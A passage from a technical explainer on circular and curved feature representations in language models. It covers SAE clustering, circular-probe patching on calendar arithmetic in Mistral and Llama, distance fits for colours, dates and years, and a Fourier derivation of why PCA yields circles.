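where $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. If even the best rotation leaves a lot of shared information, the feature doesn't split into independent parts. In practice they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each one, and keep the lowest value.

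The mixture index measures how many of the points fit into one narrow band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The vector $v$ and the number $c$ set the angle and position of the band, and $\epsilon$, here 0.1, sets its width. Gradient descent is used to find the band that contains the most points. Sheridan Feucht's *Notes on Geometry Papers* gives an example. Suppose a feature that seems two-dimensional is really two one-dimensional features, and 60% of tokens use the first while 40% use the second. A band along the first axis then contains about 60% of the points, for a score of around 0.6.

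An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M$. The weekday cloud in GPT-2 has $S = 0.95$ bits and $M = 0.475$. Ideally, seven tight, equally common clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon would score about 1.95 bits and 0.29, so the real cloud is considerably messier. But most features in GPT-2 score below 0.2 on separability and above 0.4 on mixture, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*. The weekdays therefore stand out mainly for their separability, as their mixture score is not very impressive on its own.

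### Finding the circle without looking for days

The search relies on a side effect of penalising an SAE for every dictionary vector it uses. Two perpendicular vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then almost every point on the circle needs both. With a larger dictionary, the SAE can do better by learning many vectors that point to different parts of the circle, so that one or a few suffice for any given point. Neighbouring vectors in such a set point in similar directions, so grouping dictionary vectors by similarity should put the whole set in one group.

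Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. When they trained an SAE with ten dictionary vectors on points from a single circle, the vectors spread out around it. They then drew points from two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 vectors on them. Grouping the vectors recovered the two planes almost exactly.

For a language model, the search goes as follows:

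1. Take an SAE trained on the residual stream at one layer and compute the cosine similarity between its dictionary vectors $d_j$.
2. Group similar vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster $C$, run many activations through the SAE and rebuild each one from that cluster alone, as $\sum_{j \in C} a_j d_j$, where $a_j$ is the weight the SAE gives to vector $j$. Leave out any activation for which all these weights are zero.
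4. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations, then inspect the plots or compute the two scores.

The third step does the most to isolate a concept. An activation on "Tuesday" also encodes grammar, topic and much else, and rebuilding it from the weekday cluster removes nearly all of that. Leaving out activations that don't use the cluster removes most words other than days. PCA then mostly picks up differences between weekdays.

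About 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 were divided into 1,000 clusters, and roughly 500 of the clusters were inspected by hand. In three that stood out, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. All 1,000 clusters were then ranked by $S \times (1 - M)$, with $S$ and $M$ each averaged over several pairs of principal components. The days cluster ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

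The researchers had already picked out the three clusters by looking at plots, so these ranks show that the scores match what people saw. The ranks are also fairly sensitive to the formula. When Engels and colleagues instead ranked each cluster by its better position on the two separate scores, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Several clusters that outranked the days have no obvious meaning. Even so, checking only the top 28 clusters on the first ranking would have been enough to find all three circles, so the scores could save a lot of work.

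### Why the circle is in components 2 and 3

Intensity, as noted earlier, takes up the first component in GPT-2 and leaves the circle to the second and third. A simple model of the cone shows when this happens. Let $m$, $u$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors and let

$$x = s\,(m + \rho\cos\theta\, u + \rho\sin\theta\, w)$$

Here $\theta$ is the day's angle, $s$ is the intensity, and $\rho$ is the radius of the circle relative to its height along the cone. If the intensity is independent of the day and the angles are evenly spread, the variance along $m$ is $\mathrm{Var}(s)$, and the variance along each axis of the circle is $\rho^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]/2$. Intensity becomes the first component whenever

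$$\mathrm{Var}(s) > \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]$$

For instance, if $s$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this holds for any $\rho$ below about 0.71. Dictionary vectors in one cluster point in similar directions by construction, so the cone is narrow and $\rho$ is small. Ordinary text mentions weekdays in many different ways, so the intensity varies. It is therefore unsurprising that the circle comes second.

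### Days and months in Mistral

Engels and colleagues trained their own SAEs for Mistral 7B, a larger open model, on over a billion tokens. Each SAE had 65,536 dictionary vectors, too many for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2, so they linked each vector to its two nearest neighbours, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters. If the similarity threshold is too low, everything merges into one cluster, and if it is too high, every vector ends up alone. The weekday cluster appears over a reasonably wide range in between.

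They inspected about 2,000 of these clusters and found the days and months again, both as circles in calendar order. The Mistral circles have some points that GPT-2's lack. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. The search used no information linking winter to December. This is good evidence that position on the circle reflects time of year, though each season could still have its own separate point, as each month does.

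### Two calendar tasks

A circle that appears when GPT-2 reads the word "Tuesday" might be irrelevant to anything the model does. To find out whether models use such circles, Engels and colleagues needed a task where the order of the days matters. They chose calendar arithmetic, with prompts of two forms:

- "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
- "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

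The 49 weekday prompts combine seven starting days with durations of one to seven days. The 144 month prompts combine twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months. A model answers a prompt correctly if it gives the right day or month a higher score than any other.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
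| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but does no better than guessing at these tasks. So a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. The rest of the experiments therefore use Mistral and Llama.

Mistral and Llama make different kinds of mistakes on weekdays. Of Mistral's 37 mistakes across both tasks, 30 are exactly one day or month too early. For example, it answers "Sunday" for seven days from Monday, and it gets all seven of the seven-day prompts wrong. Llama answers "Tuesday" in 11 of its 20 weekday mistakes, which looks more like a default guess than a counting error. Wording also seems to matter. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" It got 92% right on weekdays and 82%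 on months, so weekdays were the easier task, unlike with the earlier prompts. Oddly, neither Mistral nor Llama 3 can solve the same problems when Engels and colleagues write them as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

When PCA was run directly on the activations at the day or month token, the circles appeared in the top two components at many layers, such as layer 30 of Mistral for days and layer 5 of Llama for months. Intensity is no longer the first component, probably because every prompt uses the same template and so mentions the day in the same way. However, the duration comes before the day in these prompts, so it can affect the activation on "Monday". At some layers, the plots show stripes caused by the duration, either alongside a circle or instead of one.

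### Replacing one day with another

The central experiment changes the model's internal representation of the day without changing the text. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the researcher moves the activation on "Monday" to Thursday's place on the circle. If later layers use the position on the circle to determine the day, the model should now answer "Saturday".

To carry this out, Engels and colleagues first need to locate the circle. Let $W$ be the matrix whose five rows are the top five principal components of the activations $x_j$ at the day token, and let $\alpha_j$ be the number of the day in prompt $j$. They fit a linear map $P$, the circular probe, from these five coordinates to the unit circle:

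$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum_j \left\lVert P'W x_j - \mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

For months, 12 replaces 7. They then replace the activation with

$$x^* = \bar x + W^\top P^+\left(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar x\right)$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean activation over all prompts, $\alpha'$ is the new day, and $P^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$, which turns a point in the plane back into five coordinates. (The printed formula subtracts $\bar x$ itself from a point with two coordinates, which is impossible, so $PW\bar x$ is presumably what they meant.) Since $WW^\top$ and $PP^+$ are both identity matrices, applying the probe to the new activation gives exactly $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$.

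This test is demanding because the formula uses only Thursday's angle, not an activation from a real Thursday prompt, and sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average. The patched activations for different days therefore differ only in their two coordinates in that plane. The original prompt's duration still reaches the rest of the model through its own token.

They moved each weekday prompt to each of the six other days, for 294 experiments per layer, and each month prompt to each of the eleven other months, for 1,584. They scored each experiment using logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, by subtracting the logit of the new correct answer ("Saturday" in the example) from that of the original one ("Wednesday"). A negative difference means the model now gives the new answer a higher probability than the original.

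Three other interventions served as comparisons. The first replaced the whole activation at the day token with the activation from a real prompt about the new day, which gives roughly the best result any patch at that position could achieve. The second replaced only the top five principal components. The third replaced the whole activation with the average, which erases the day without substituting another.

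In early layers of both models and on both tasks, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. From around layers 15 to 17, changing the day or month at its original position had less and less effect, because the model had by then copied it to the final token, where it would produce the answer.

The circle patch usually also worked better than replacing the top five components, even though the circle lies inside those five. This is probably because the model also stores information about the day outside them. The five-component patch leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so any trace of Monday there remains and can interfere with Thursday, whereas the circle patch sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average. Engels and colleagues chose averaging because a model may have such backup pathways. The experiment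 therefore shows that the circle's plane is sufficient to give the model the day, but not that it is necessary, since a model that lost only the circle might recover the day from the rest of the activation.

It is also unclear whether the circular order contributed anything. As the previous section explained, a probe on five components can fit seven days in almost any order. If the researchers had trained the probe on the days in a scrambled order, each day would still have had its own point in the plane, and moving between those points might have changed the answer just as well. None of the three comparisons tests this, so the patching results at this stage show only that the plane distinguishes the days.

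### Moving off the circle

Engels and colleagues next tested how the model responds to points that no prompt would produce. They replaced $\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')$ in the formula above with $(r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta)$ and tried 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, for a total of 2,100 points per prompt setting. They did this at layer 5 of Mistral for durations of two, three, four and five days, and coloured each point by the model's top answer.

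"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" concludes that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day, so that each day corresponds to a wedge of the plane and the radius matters much less. This fits the description of a weekday as a ray from the centre, with distance along the ray as intensity. It would also explain why it doesn't matter that the probe's circle has a radius of exactly 1, which nothing in the model requires.

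The wedges don't show that the angle is a continuous quantity for the model. The researchers recorded only the top answer, and with seven possible answers, the plane must divide into regions with sharp borders whether the probabilities change gradually or suddenly. A model with seven separate directions, each scored by its own linear function, would also produce wedges, since at large radii only the angle determines which function scores highest. Engels and colleagues looked at continuity separately with their early and late phrases, but Gupta and colleagues have since challenged their interpretation.

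### Testing the plane from the autoencoder

The SAE found its circle in general text, but the patching used a different circle, which the probe found in 49 labelled prompts. To connect the two, Engels and colleagues projected the activations from the calendar task onto the plane of the weekday cluster from layer 8 of Mistral. The days formed a circle there too. The researchers then fitted a circular probe within this plane and repeated the patching.

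At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01 with the SAE's plane, which makes the new answer about 7 times as likely as the original one in a typical case. With the ordinary probe, the difference was −2.58, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely. So the SAE's plane is somewhat less effective but clearly works.

When Engels and colleagues applied both layer 8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary probe failed completely, with a difference of 0.029, while the SAE's reached −2.32. They see this as a hint that the SAE found something closer to the model's "true" feature. A simpler possibility is that the ordinary probe fitted peculiarities of 49 similar prompts at one layer, which the SAE could not have done because it learned from a billion varied tokens. Both explanations could be true, and both favour the SAE's plane.

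This test is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it addresses most of the concern about scrambled calendars. The SAE was trained without any labels for days, and the plane came from its dictionary before the calendar task was introduced. The researchers did use labels to fit the final probe, but a probe from a plane to a plane can rotate, stretch, shear or flip the seven points without changing their order around the centre, except to reverse it. If the days are in calendar order after the probe, they were in that order or its reverse before it. The main limitation is that the test covers one task in one model, at a few neighbouring layers.

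### What "causal" means here

Engels and colleagues write on their conference poster, "Yes, the circle is causal!" This is correct in the sense that changing the point on the circle changes the answer in a predictable way. But the patching experiments cannot show whether the model adds two days by rotating the point two sevenths of the way round.

Suppose one model adds two days to Thursday by rotating its point two sevenths of a turn to reach Saturday. Another uses the circle only to identify Thursday, then converts it to the number 4, adds 2, and looks up the sixth day. Moving the point from Monday to Thursday would change both models' answers from Wednesday to Saturday. The sweep over radii and angles can't distinguish them either, because both models first identify which day the point represents.

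Engels and colleagues traced roughly where the calculation happens. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. They took 40 pairs of prompts that differed in either the day or the duration and patched the outputs of these parts from one prompt into the other. The first step took place in MLPs at the day and duration tokens. A few attention heads then copied the results to the final token, where more MLPs produced the answer.

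They also looked for a representation of the answer at the final token. PCA showed no clear circle there, because the starting day and the duration accounted for too much of the variation. So they used regression to subtract everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the duration. This leaves the answer's contribution intact, because each answer occurs equally often with every starting day and every duration. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a very clear circle, with the answers in order.

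A circle of answers shows how the model stores its result but not how it computes it, because any correct method of addition could produce the same circle. Engels and colleagues therefore only suggest that Mistral uses something like the clock method, which comes from small networks trained on modular addition and combines the sines and cosines of two angles. Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum in a different way.

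### Why so few circles turned up

Engels and colleagues inspected around 2,500 clusters in two models and found five convincing circles: days, months and years in GPT-2, and days and months in Mistral. This is a small number for a paper arguing that features are often more than one-dimensional, and they say they don't know the reason. They suggest that they may have failed to recognise the meaning of some high-scoring clusters, that most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, that the clustering may be too weak, or that there may be very few such features.

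A proof by Engels and colleagues gives some support to the last possibility. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a $d$-dimensional space grows exponentially with $d$. They prove a similar result for planes and larger subspaces, but the number they can guarantee grows much more slowly. How close two planes are to perpendicular depends on the least perpendicular pair of directions, one from each plane. To keep planes as separate as single directions would be, the vectors that span them have to be about twice as close to perpendicular, which cuts the exponent to roughly a quarter. If this guarantee is close to the true limit, a model that needs to store many features would benefit greatly from keeping each one in as few dimensions as possible. But the guaranteed number is far below their upper bound, so the argument is only suggestive.

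The limits of the search probably explain more of why it found so few circles. It could find a shape only if the SAE had learned several vectors for it, those vectors were similar enough to form a cluster, and the result looked striking in a two-dimensional plot. A concept with few similar dictionary vectors could fail to form a cluster, and a curve that bends through six dimensions, like the one for character counts, could easily look unremarkable in two. Researchers who start from a known concept and vary it deliberately have since found ordered curves for many more concepts, so the small number of circles reflects the difficulty of searching without a known concept at least as much as what the models contain.

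## Colours, dates, years and other finely graded concepts

Seven weekdays are too few to determine the shape of a curve, because many different curves could pass through seven widely spaced points. A year has 365 dates and a century has 100 years, so researchers can check both the order of the values and how evenly they are spaced. Modell and colleagues did this for colours, dates and years, and proved a theorem about when distances along a curve match distances in the concept.

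### Three curves in three dimensions

The vectors for colours and dates came from an OpenAI text embedding model, which converts a whole piece of text into one vector instead of predicting the next word. Developers use such models for search, so texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Each vector has 3,072 numbers and length one. The inputs for dates were "1st January", "2nd January" and so on. The inputs for colours used the template "The color of the object is [colour]. What color is the object?", filled with names from a survey by the webcomic XKCD.

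For the years 1900 to 1999, Modell and colleagues reused the data in which Engels and colleagues had found a circle of years. The data consists of activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, rebuilt from one cluster of SAE dictionary vectors. Modell and colleagues kept only the vectors for the year tokens and scaled each to length one.

They then plotted each set in its first three principal components, from two viewing angles. The dates form a loop. The colours also form a loop, which runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange and back to red, as on a colour wheel. Both loops are stretched and bent. The years form a single curve that winds through all three dimensions.

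Two-dimensional projections are most misleading for the years. Engels and colleagues had grouped the years with the circles for days and months, but the first and last years of a century, such as 1900 and 1999, are not adjacent. The curve for the years can look like a closed circle in one projection, and only a projection from another angle shows that its ends don't meet. The extra bends in the curve may also be useful to the model, since they let later layers compute more functions of the year in a single linear step.

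PCA is a reasonable tool for finding such shapes. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022) proved in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* that, for a broad class of high-dimensional data, the principal component scores lie close to a manifold with the same topology as the underlying values. Their result doesn't guarantee that three components are enough.

The colour loop depends partly on which colours Modell and colleagues included. They removed colours with low saturation or high brightness, names that didn't obviously refer to a colour (such as fruits and gemstones), and some other outliers. The remaining colours differ mostly in hue, which is circular. If they had kept the greys and pastels, the points might well have formed a surface instead of a loop.

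### From order to distance

The ordering test from the section on procedure, which follows links between nearest neighbours, put the hundred years almost perfectly in order, and there is no realistic chance of that happening by luck. But ranks carry no information about spacing. A curve that squeezed 1900 to 1950 into a tenth of its length would get the same score as one that spaced the years evenly. To connect spacing with meaning, Modell and colleagues assume that nearby values satisfy

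$$\mathrm{CosSim}\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the unit vector for concept value $z$, and $d$ is the distance between two values in the concept, such as the number of days between two dates. The function $g$ is smooth, with $g(0) = 1$ and $g'(0) < 0$. The cosine similarity between the vectors for two nearby values therefore depends only on how far apart the values are, and it falls as the squared distance grows. The assumption does not cover values that are far apart.

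The theorem states that if this holds, every path through the concept and the matching path on the manifold have proportional lengths:

$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L_{\text{concept}}$$

The reason is short. For two unit vectors, the squared straight-line distance is $2 - 2\,\mathrm{CosSim}$. Substituting the assumption gives

$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 = 2g(0) - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

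so a small step of size $d$ in the concept moves the activation by about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. Now cut a long path into $n$ equal steps and add them up. The error in each step is at most proportional to $1/n^2$, so the total error is at most proportional to $1/n$ and disappears as the steps get smaller.

For a small example, place month $m$ at the angle $\theta = 2\pi m/12$ on a loop with a ripple:

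$$\phi(\theta) = \big(\sqrt{0.8}\cos\theta,\ \sqrt{0.8}\sin\theta,\ \sqrt{0.2}\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt{0.2}\sin 2\theta\big)$$

Two points separated by an angle $\Delta$ have cosine similarity $0.8\cos\Delta + 0.2\cos 2\Delta$, which is about $1 - 0.8\Delta^2$ when $\Delta$ is small. So $g'(0) = -0.8$, and each radian of the year covers $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$ units of curve. A month is $\pi/6$ radians, so it covers about 0.66 units.

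| Gap | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | Sum of one-month hops | Length along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 3 months | −0.20 | 1.55 | 1.93 | 1.99 |
| 6 months | −0.60 | 1.79 | 3.86 | 3.97 |

The straight-line distance is barely larger for months six apart than for months three apart, because it cuts across the loop. The sum of the hops along the loop doubles, as it should. Distances in a nearest-neighbour graph are also sums of hops, and the total here is about 3% short of the true length.

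The key assumption is that the same $g$ applies everywhere. January and February must be as similar as July and August, which means that the curve covers equal distances for equal steps in the concept. The theorem follows almost immediately from this assumption. Any given curve is evenly spaced on some scale, because we can relabel each value with its position along the curve. So a good fit is informative only if there is some independent reason for the scale.

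### How well the distances fit

Modell and colleagues measured the distance along the neighbour graph between every pair of points and compared it with the distance in the concept. For dates, with distance counted in days around the year, the Pearson correlation was 0.97. Cosine similarity did not track calendar distance for dates far apart, which is consistent with the assumption.

The years failed on the obvious scale. When distance was simply the number of years between two dates, the plot showed no regular straight line, and recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with

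$$\log(2019 - \text{year})$$

where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. The correlation on this scale was 0.99. Cosine similarity also depended closely on distance, with a score of 0.84 on Chatterjee's correlation coefficient, a measure that reaches 1 when one quantity is an exact function of the other. The order of the years is the same on both scales, so the ordering test could never have told them apart.

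On the logarithmic scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 takes up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Half of the curve's length comes after 1970.

The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence for the logarithmic scale than it looks, because distances on the plain and logarithmic scales are themselves correlated at about 0.93 over this century. Even if GPT-2 followed the logarithmic scale exactly, the plain scale would still score about 0.93, so a correlation above 0.9 is easy to reach. The stronger evidence is that the plain scale consistently errs in the same direction for recent years in the plot. However, Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, and a reference year slightly before or after 2019 would fit almost as well.

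However, there is independent evidence that models compress the distant past. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. In most of the models, a logarithmic scale measured outwards from 2025 best predicted the ratings. When the prompt said "number" instead of "year", an ordinary logarithmic scale starting from zero usually predicted best, so the models were not just treating years as large numbers. The study used 2025 as the reference year for every model, although a separate estimate put it between 2010 and 2024 in the five models where it was reasonably clear. The study also found that three text embedding models crowd together years in the distant past and distant future.

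Durations show a similar compression. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) found that the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years are roughly equal in language models' internal representations. Together, these results make it unlikely that the compression is a quirk of GPT-2 or its SAE, though none confirms the exact formula.

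For colours, with distance measured as an angle around the hue circle, Modell and colleagues call the match only weakly plausible.

All these fits depend on researchers' choices. For the text embeddings, distances matched a simple scale only after projection onto the first few principal components. Modell and colleagues found clear structure in the other components too, so those components are not just noise. They suspect that the similarities the model represents are much richer than a calendar or a colour wheel. The first of May, for example, is a public holiday in many countries as well as the day after 30 April. The fits also depend on the neighbour graph, where one false link across the loop would make June a neighbour of December and shorten many paths. Modell and colleagues note that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

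### Embedding models and language models

Two of the three examples come from an embedding model, which limits what they show. Cosine similarity between the model's vectors is meant to track similarity of meaning, so it is not very surprising that it falls as dates move apart. The vectors are also the model's final output, so the loop cannot affect any later computation inside the model.

The year data come from a language model, but Engels and colleagues chose that cluster of SAE vectors partly because its plot looked ordered. That selection can't explain a rank correlation above 0.99 across a century, but it does mean that the clean curve describes one filtered component of the activation. The raw activations on "1943" may look much messier.

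Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave colour descriptions to six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the similarities between activations with distances in CIE–LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Llama scored 0.24 at layer 0, before any transformer layer had run, and 0.14 at the final layer. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", matched much better than those without one, such as "dull teal". In Llama, their scores peaked at 0.36 and 0.09 respectively.

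This is compatible with the colour loop, because Loyola and colleagues compared whole activations, while Modell and colleagues looked at a few components of an embedding, for colours selected to differ in hue. A linear probe at layer 4 of Llama could also separate warm colours from cool ones with 95% accuracy. Hue is probably present but accounts for only a small part of how similar the model's activations are for two colour phrases. A PCA plot of carefully chosen prompts can make that small part look like the whole representation.

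### A catalogue from one layer of Llama

Bhalla and colleagues looked for shapes in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B without first passing them through an SAE. For each of nine concepts, they recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token of each input.

| Concept | Input | Samples | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "The hex code [code] is for the color" | about 900 | paraboloid |
| Temperature | "Today it's [number] degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | line |
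| Age | "They are [number] years old." | 99 | line |
| Year | "The date is [year]" | 199 | helix |
| Day | "It's [time] on [day]" | 420 | circle |
| Location | "The geographical coordinates [latitude, longitude] are in the country of" | about 4,000 | hierarchical tree |
| Formality | sentences from an existing dataset | 1,000 | line |
| Sentence length | text from Wikipedia | 5,000 | line |
| Political bias | texts partly written by GPT-5 | varies | one-dimensional, continuous |

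The colour prompts give each colour as a hex code, a string of six characters that specifies how much red, green and blue it contains (for example, #FF8800 is an orange). The prompts contain no colour names, so the model has to work out the colour from the code. The activations form a paraboloid, a surface shaped like a bowl, with hue going round it and lightness as a further dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is two, whereas Modell and colleagues' loop has an intrinsic dimension of one. The two results are consistent, since removing the pale and greyish colours from the bowl could easily leave something like a ring.

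But the colour prompt ends just where a colour name should come next, so the activation there probably encodes the model's prediction, such as "orange", along with the colour it has computed. The surface might therefore partly reflect which colour names are plausible next words. The temperature prompt has less of this problem, because the word after "outside" need not describe heat.

The helix for years also differs from the curve in GPT-2. A helix moves forward as it goes round, which suits a quantity with a repeating part. The last digit of the year is an obvious candidate for the repeating part, especially since some SAE features for these activations switch on once every ten years.

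The names in the last column describe PCA plots, and are weaker claims than those Modell and colleagues make from distance fits. "Line" means that the values appear in a graded sequence, but equal differences in temperature or age need not have equal lengths. The catalogue's strength is its range, which shows that ordered shapes are not limited to calendar concepts. We would expect this if the shapes come from regularities in how people use words, as Karkada and colleagues propose.

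### Moving an activation along the shape

Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether five of these shapes affect Llama's output: temperature, age, years, colours and days. For temperature, the test goes as follows:

1. Run PCA on the activations and keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance.
2. Divide the temperatures into between five and ten equal ranges and compute the centroid of each.
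3. Place five to ten evenly spaced points on the straight line from each centroid to the next.
4. Take a prompt with a middling temperature, and add to its activation the displacement from the overall mean to one of these points.
5. Let the model continue from ", which is" and record the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning".

In symbols, the fourth step is

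$$x^* = x_{\text{base}} + Uz$$

where $z$ holds the chosen point's coordinates relative to the mean and the columns of $U$ are the components. For age, the model continues from "They are" and the target words are "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly". For colours, the targets are seven colour names from red to purple.

The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected order as the activation moved, so these components carry information that later layers use. Modell and colleagues could not establish this because they made no interventions.

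It is weaker evidence that the shape itself matters. Temperature and age form lines, and steering with an ordinary concept direction already pushes activations along a line. The test as described also doesn't compare these pushes with equally large ones in unrelated directions, or with a shortcut that leaves the curve. Some of the smooth change is to be expected, because the points between centroids are closely spaced and a small change in activation usually changes a network's output only slightly.

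The fourth step is also a problem for closed shapes, because it puts the activation on the chosen point only if the base prompt's activation is at the mean of the cloud. A moderate temperature on a straight line is close to the mean, but no day on a circle is. Suppose the base prompt is about Thursday and the target is Monday. Adding Monday's displacement from the centre to an activation at Thursday gives a point whose angle is halfway between the two days. The patch would still shift the output towards Monday, but the patched activations would not trace the weekday circle.

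## Why months form circles and years form waves

The circle of months and the winding curve of years follow from the same fact about PCA. If the similarity between two activations depends only on how far apart their concept values are, the principal components are waves, ordered from slow to fast. Karkada and colleagues used this fact to derive both shapes from the way people write about time. Their derivation is the best explanation so far of why the shapes appear in so many models. There is reason for caution, though, because for more than fifty years statisticians have been getting arches and waves from ordered data through the same mathematics, often when nothing in the data oscillates.

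### Four seasons, then any cycle

Suppose a model's vectors for the four seasons have these dot products:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The score for two seasons depends only on how far apart they are. Neighbours score 0.4 and opposites score 0.1. Each row of the matrix is therefore the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

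Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The vector (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same eigenvalue. With these two vectors as coordinates, winter is at the right, spring at the top, summer at the left and autumn at the bottom, so the seasons form a circle in calendar order. A third eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has eigenvalue 0.3 and separates winter and summer from spring and autumn. PCA removes the last eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), when it subtracts the mean. The remaining eigenvalues sum to 2.1, and the two that form the circle contribute 1.8 of that, or 86% of the variance.

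A PCA plot shows these eigenvectors. PCA diagonalises the covariance matrix $X^\top X/n$, while the table of dot products is $XX^\top$. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues, apart from the factor $n$, and each eigenvector of $XX^\top$, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, lists the points' coordinates on one principal component. The table of similarities between centroids therefore determines their PCA plot.

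The argument works for any cycle. Number the values $j = 0, \dots, N-1$ and let $C(d)$ be the similarity of two values $d$ steps apart, with $C(d) = C(-d)$. Try the wave $\cos(\omega j)$ with $\omega = 2\pi n/N$, which goes through $n$ full cycles. Multiplying it by the similarity matrix gives

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos(\omega(j+d)) = \cos(\omega j)\sum_d C(d)\cos(\omega d) - \sin(\omega j)\sum_d C(d)\sin(\omega d)$$

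The last sum is zero because each step forwards cancels the same step backwards. What remains is the original wave times a constant:

$$\lambda_n = \sum_d C(d)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n d}{N}\right)$$

The wave $\sin(\omega j)$ has the same eigenvalue. A sine and a cosine of equal size trace a circle, so each frequency contributes a plane in which the values go round $n$ times. (The exception is the fastest wave in a cycle with an even number of values. It only alternates between plus and minus, as the third eigenvector for the seasons does.)

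The order of the planes depends on $C$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_n$ measures how closely the similarity curve resembles a wave with $n$ peaks, and a curve that declines smoothly from one peak resembles the slowest wave most. PCA therefore returns the circle first, followed by the plane in which the values go round twice. That second plane gives the loop of months its saddle shape. But the derivation does not guarantee this order. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 0.8 and the circle only 0.4.

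Physicists independently found the same result. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) shows that PCA of a system with the same statistics at every site approximately returns Fourier modes, which are sine and cosine waves across the lattice. Whether PCA can locate a phase transition then depends on whether one of these waves tracks the physical quantity that changes.

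### From co-occurring words to a circle

To explain why a model's similarities should depend only on distance, Karkada and colleagues look at its training text. "January" appears near "February" more often than near "August", and the same gap in the calendar produces roughly the same effect at any time of year. They call this translation symmetry. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, the assumption is that

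$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, \tilde C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

They checked it on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. From the counts they computed

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

which is zero when two words co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts. If they co-occur twice as often, it is 0.67. For the months, the entries depended closely on the interval and fell off roughly exponentially. The exception was the diagonal, where each month meets itself. An error there adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it leaves the waves and their order unchanged, though it does alter their relative sizes.

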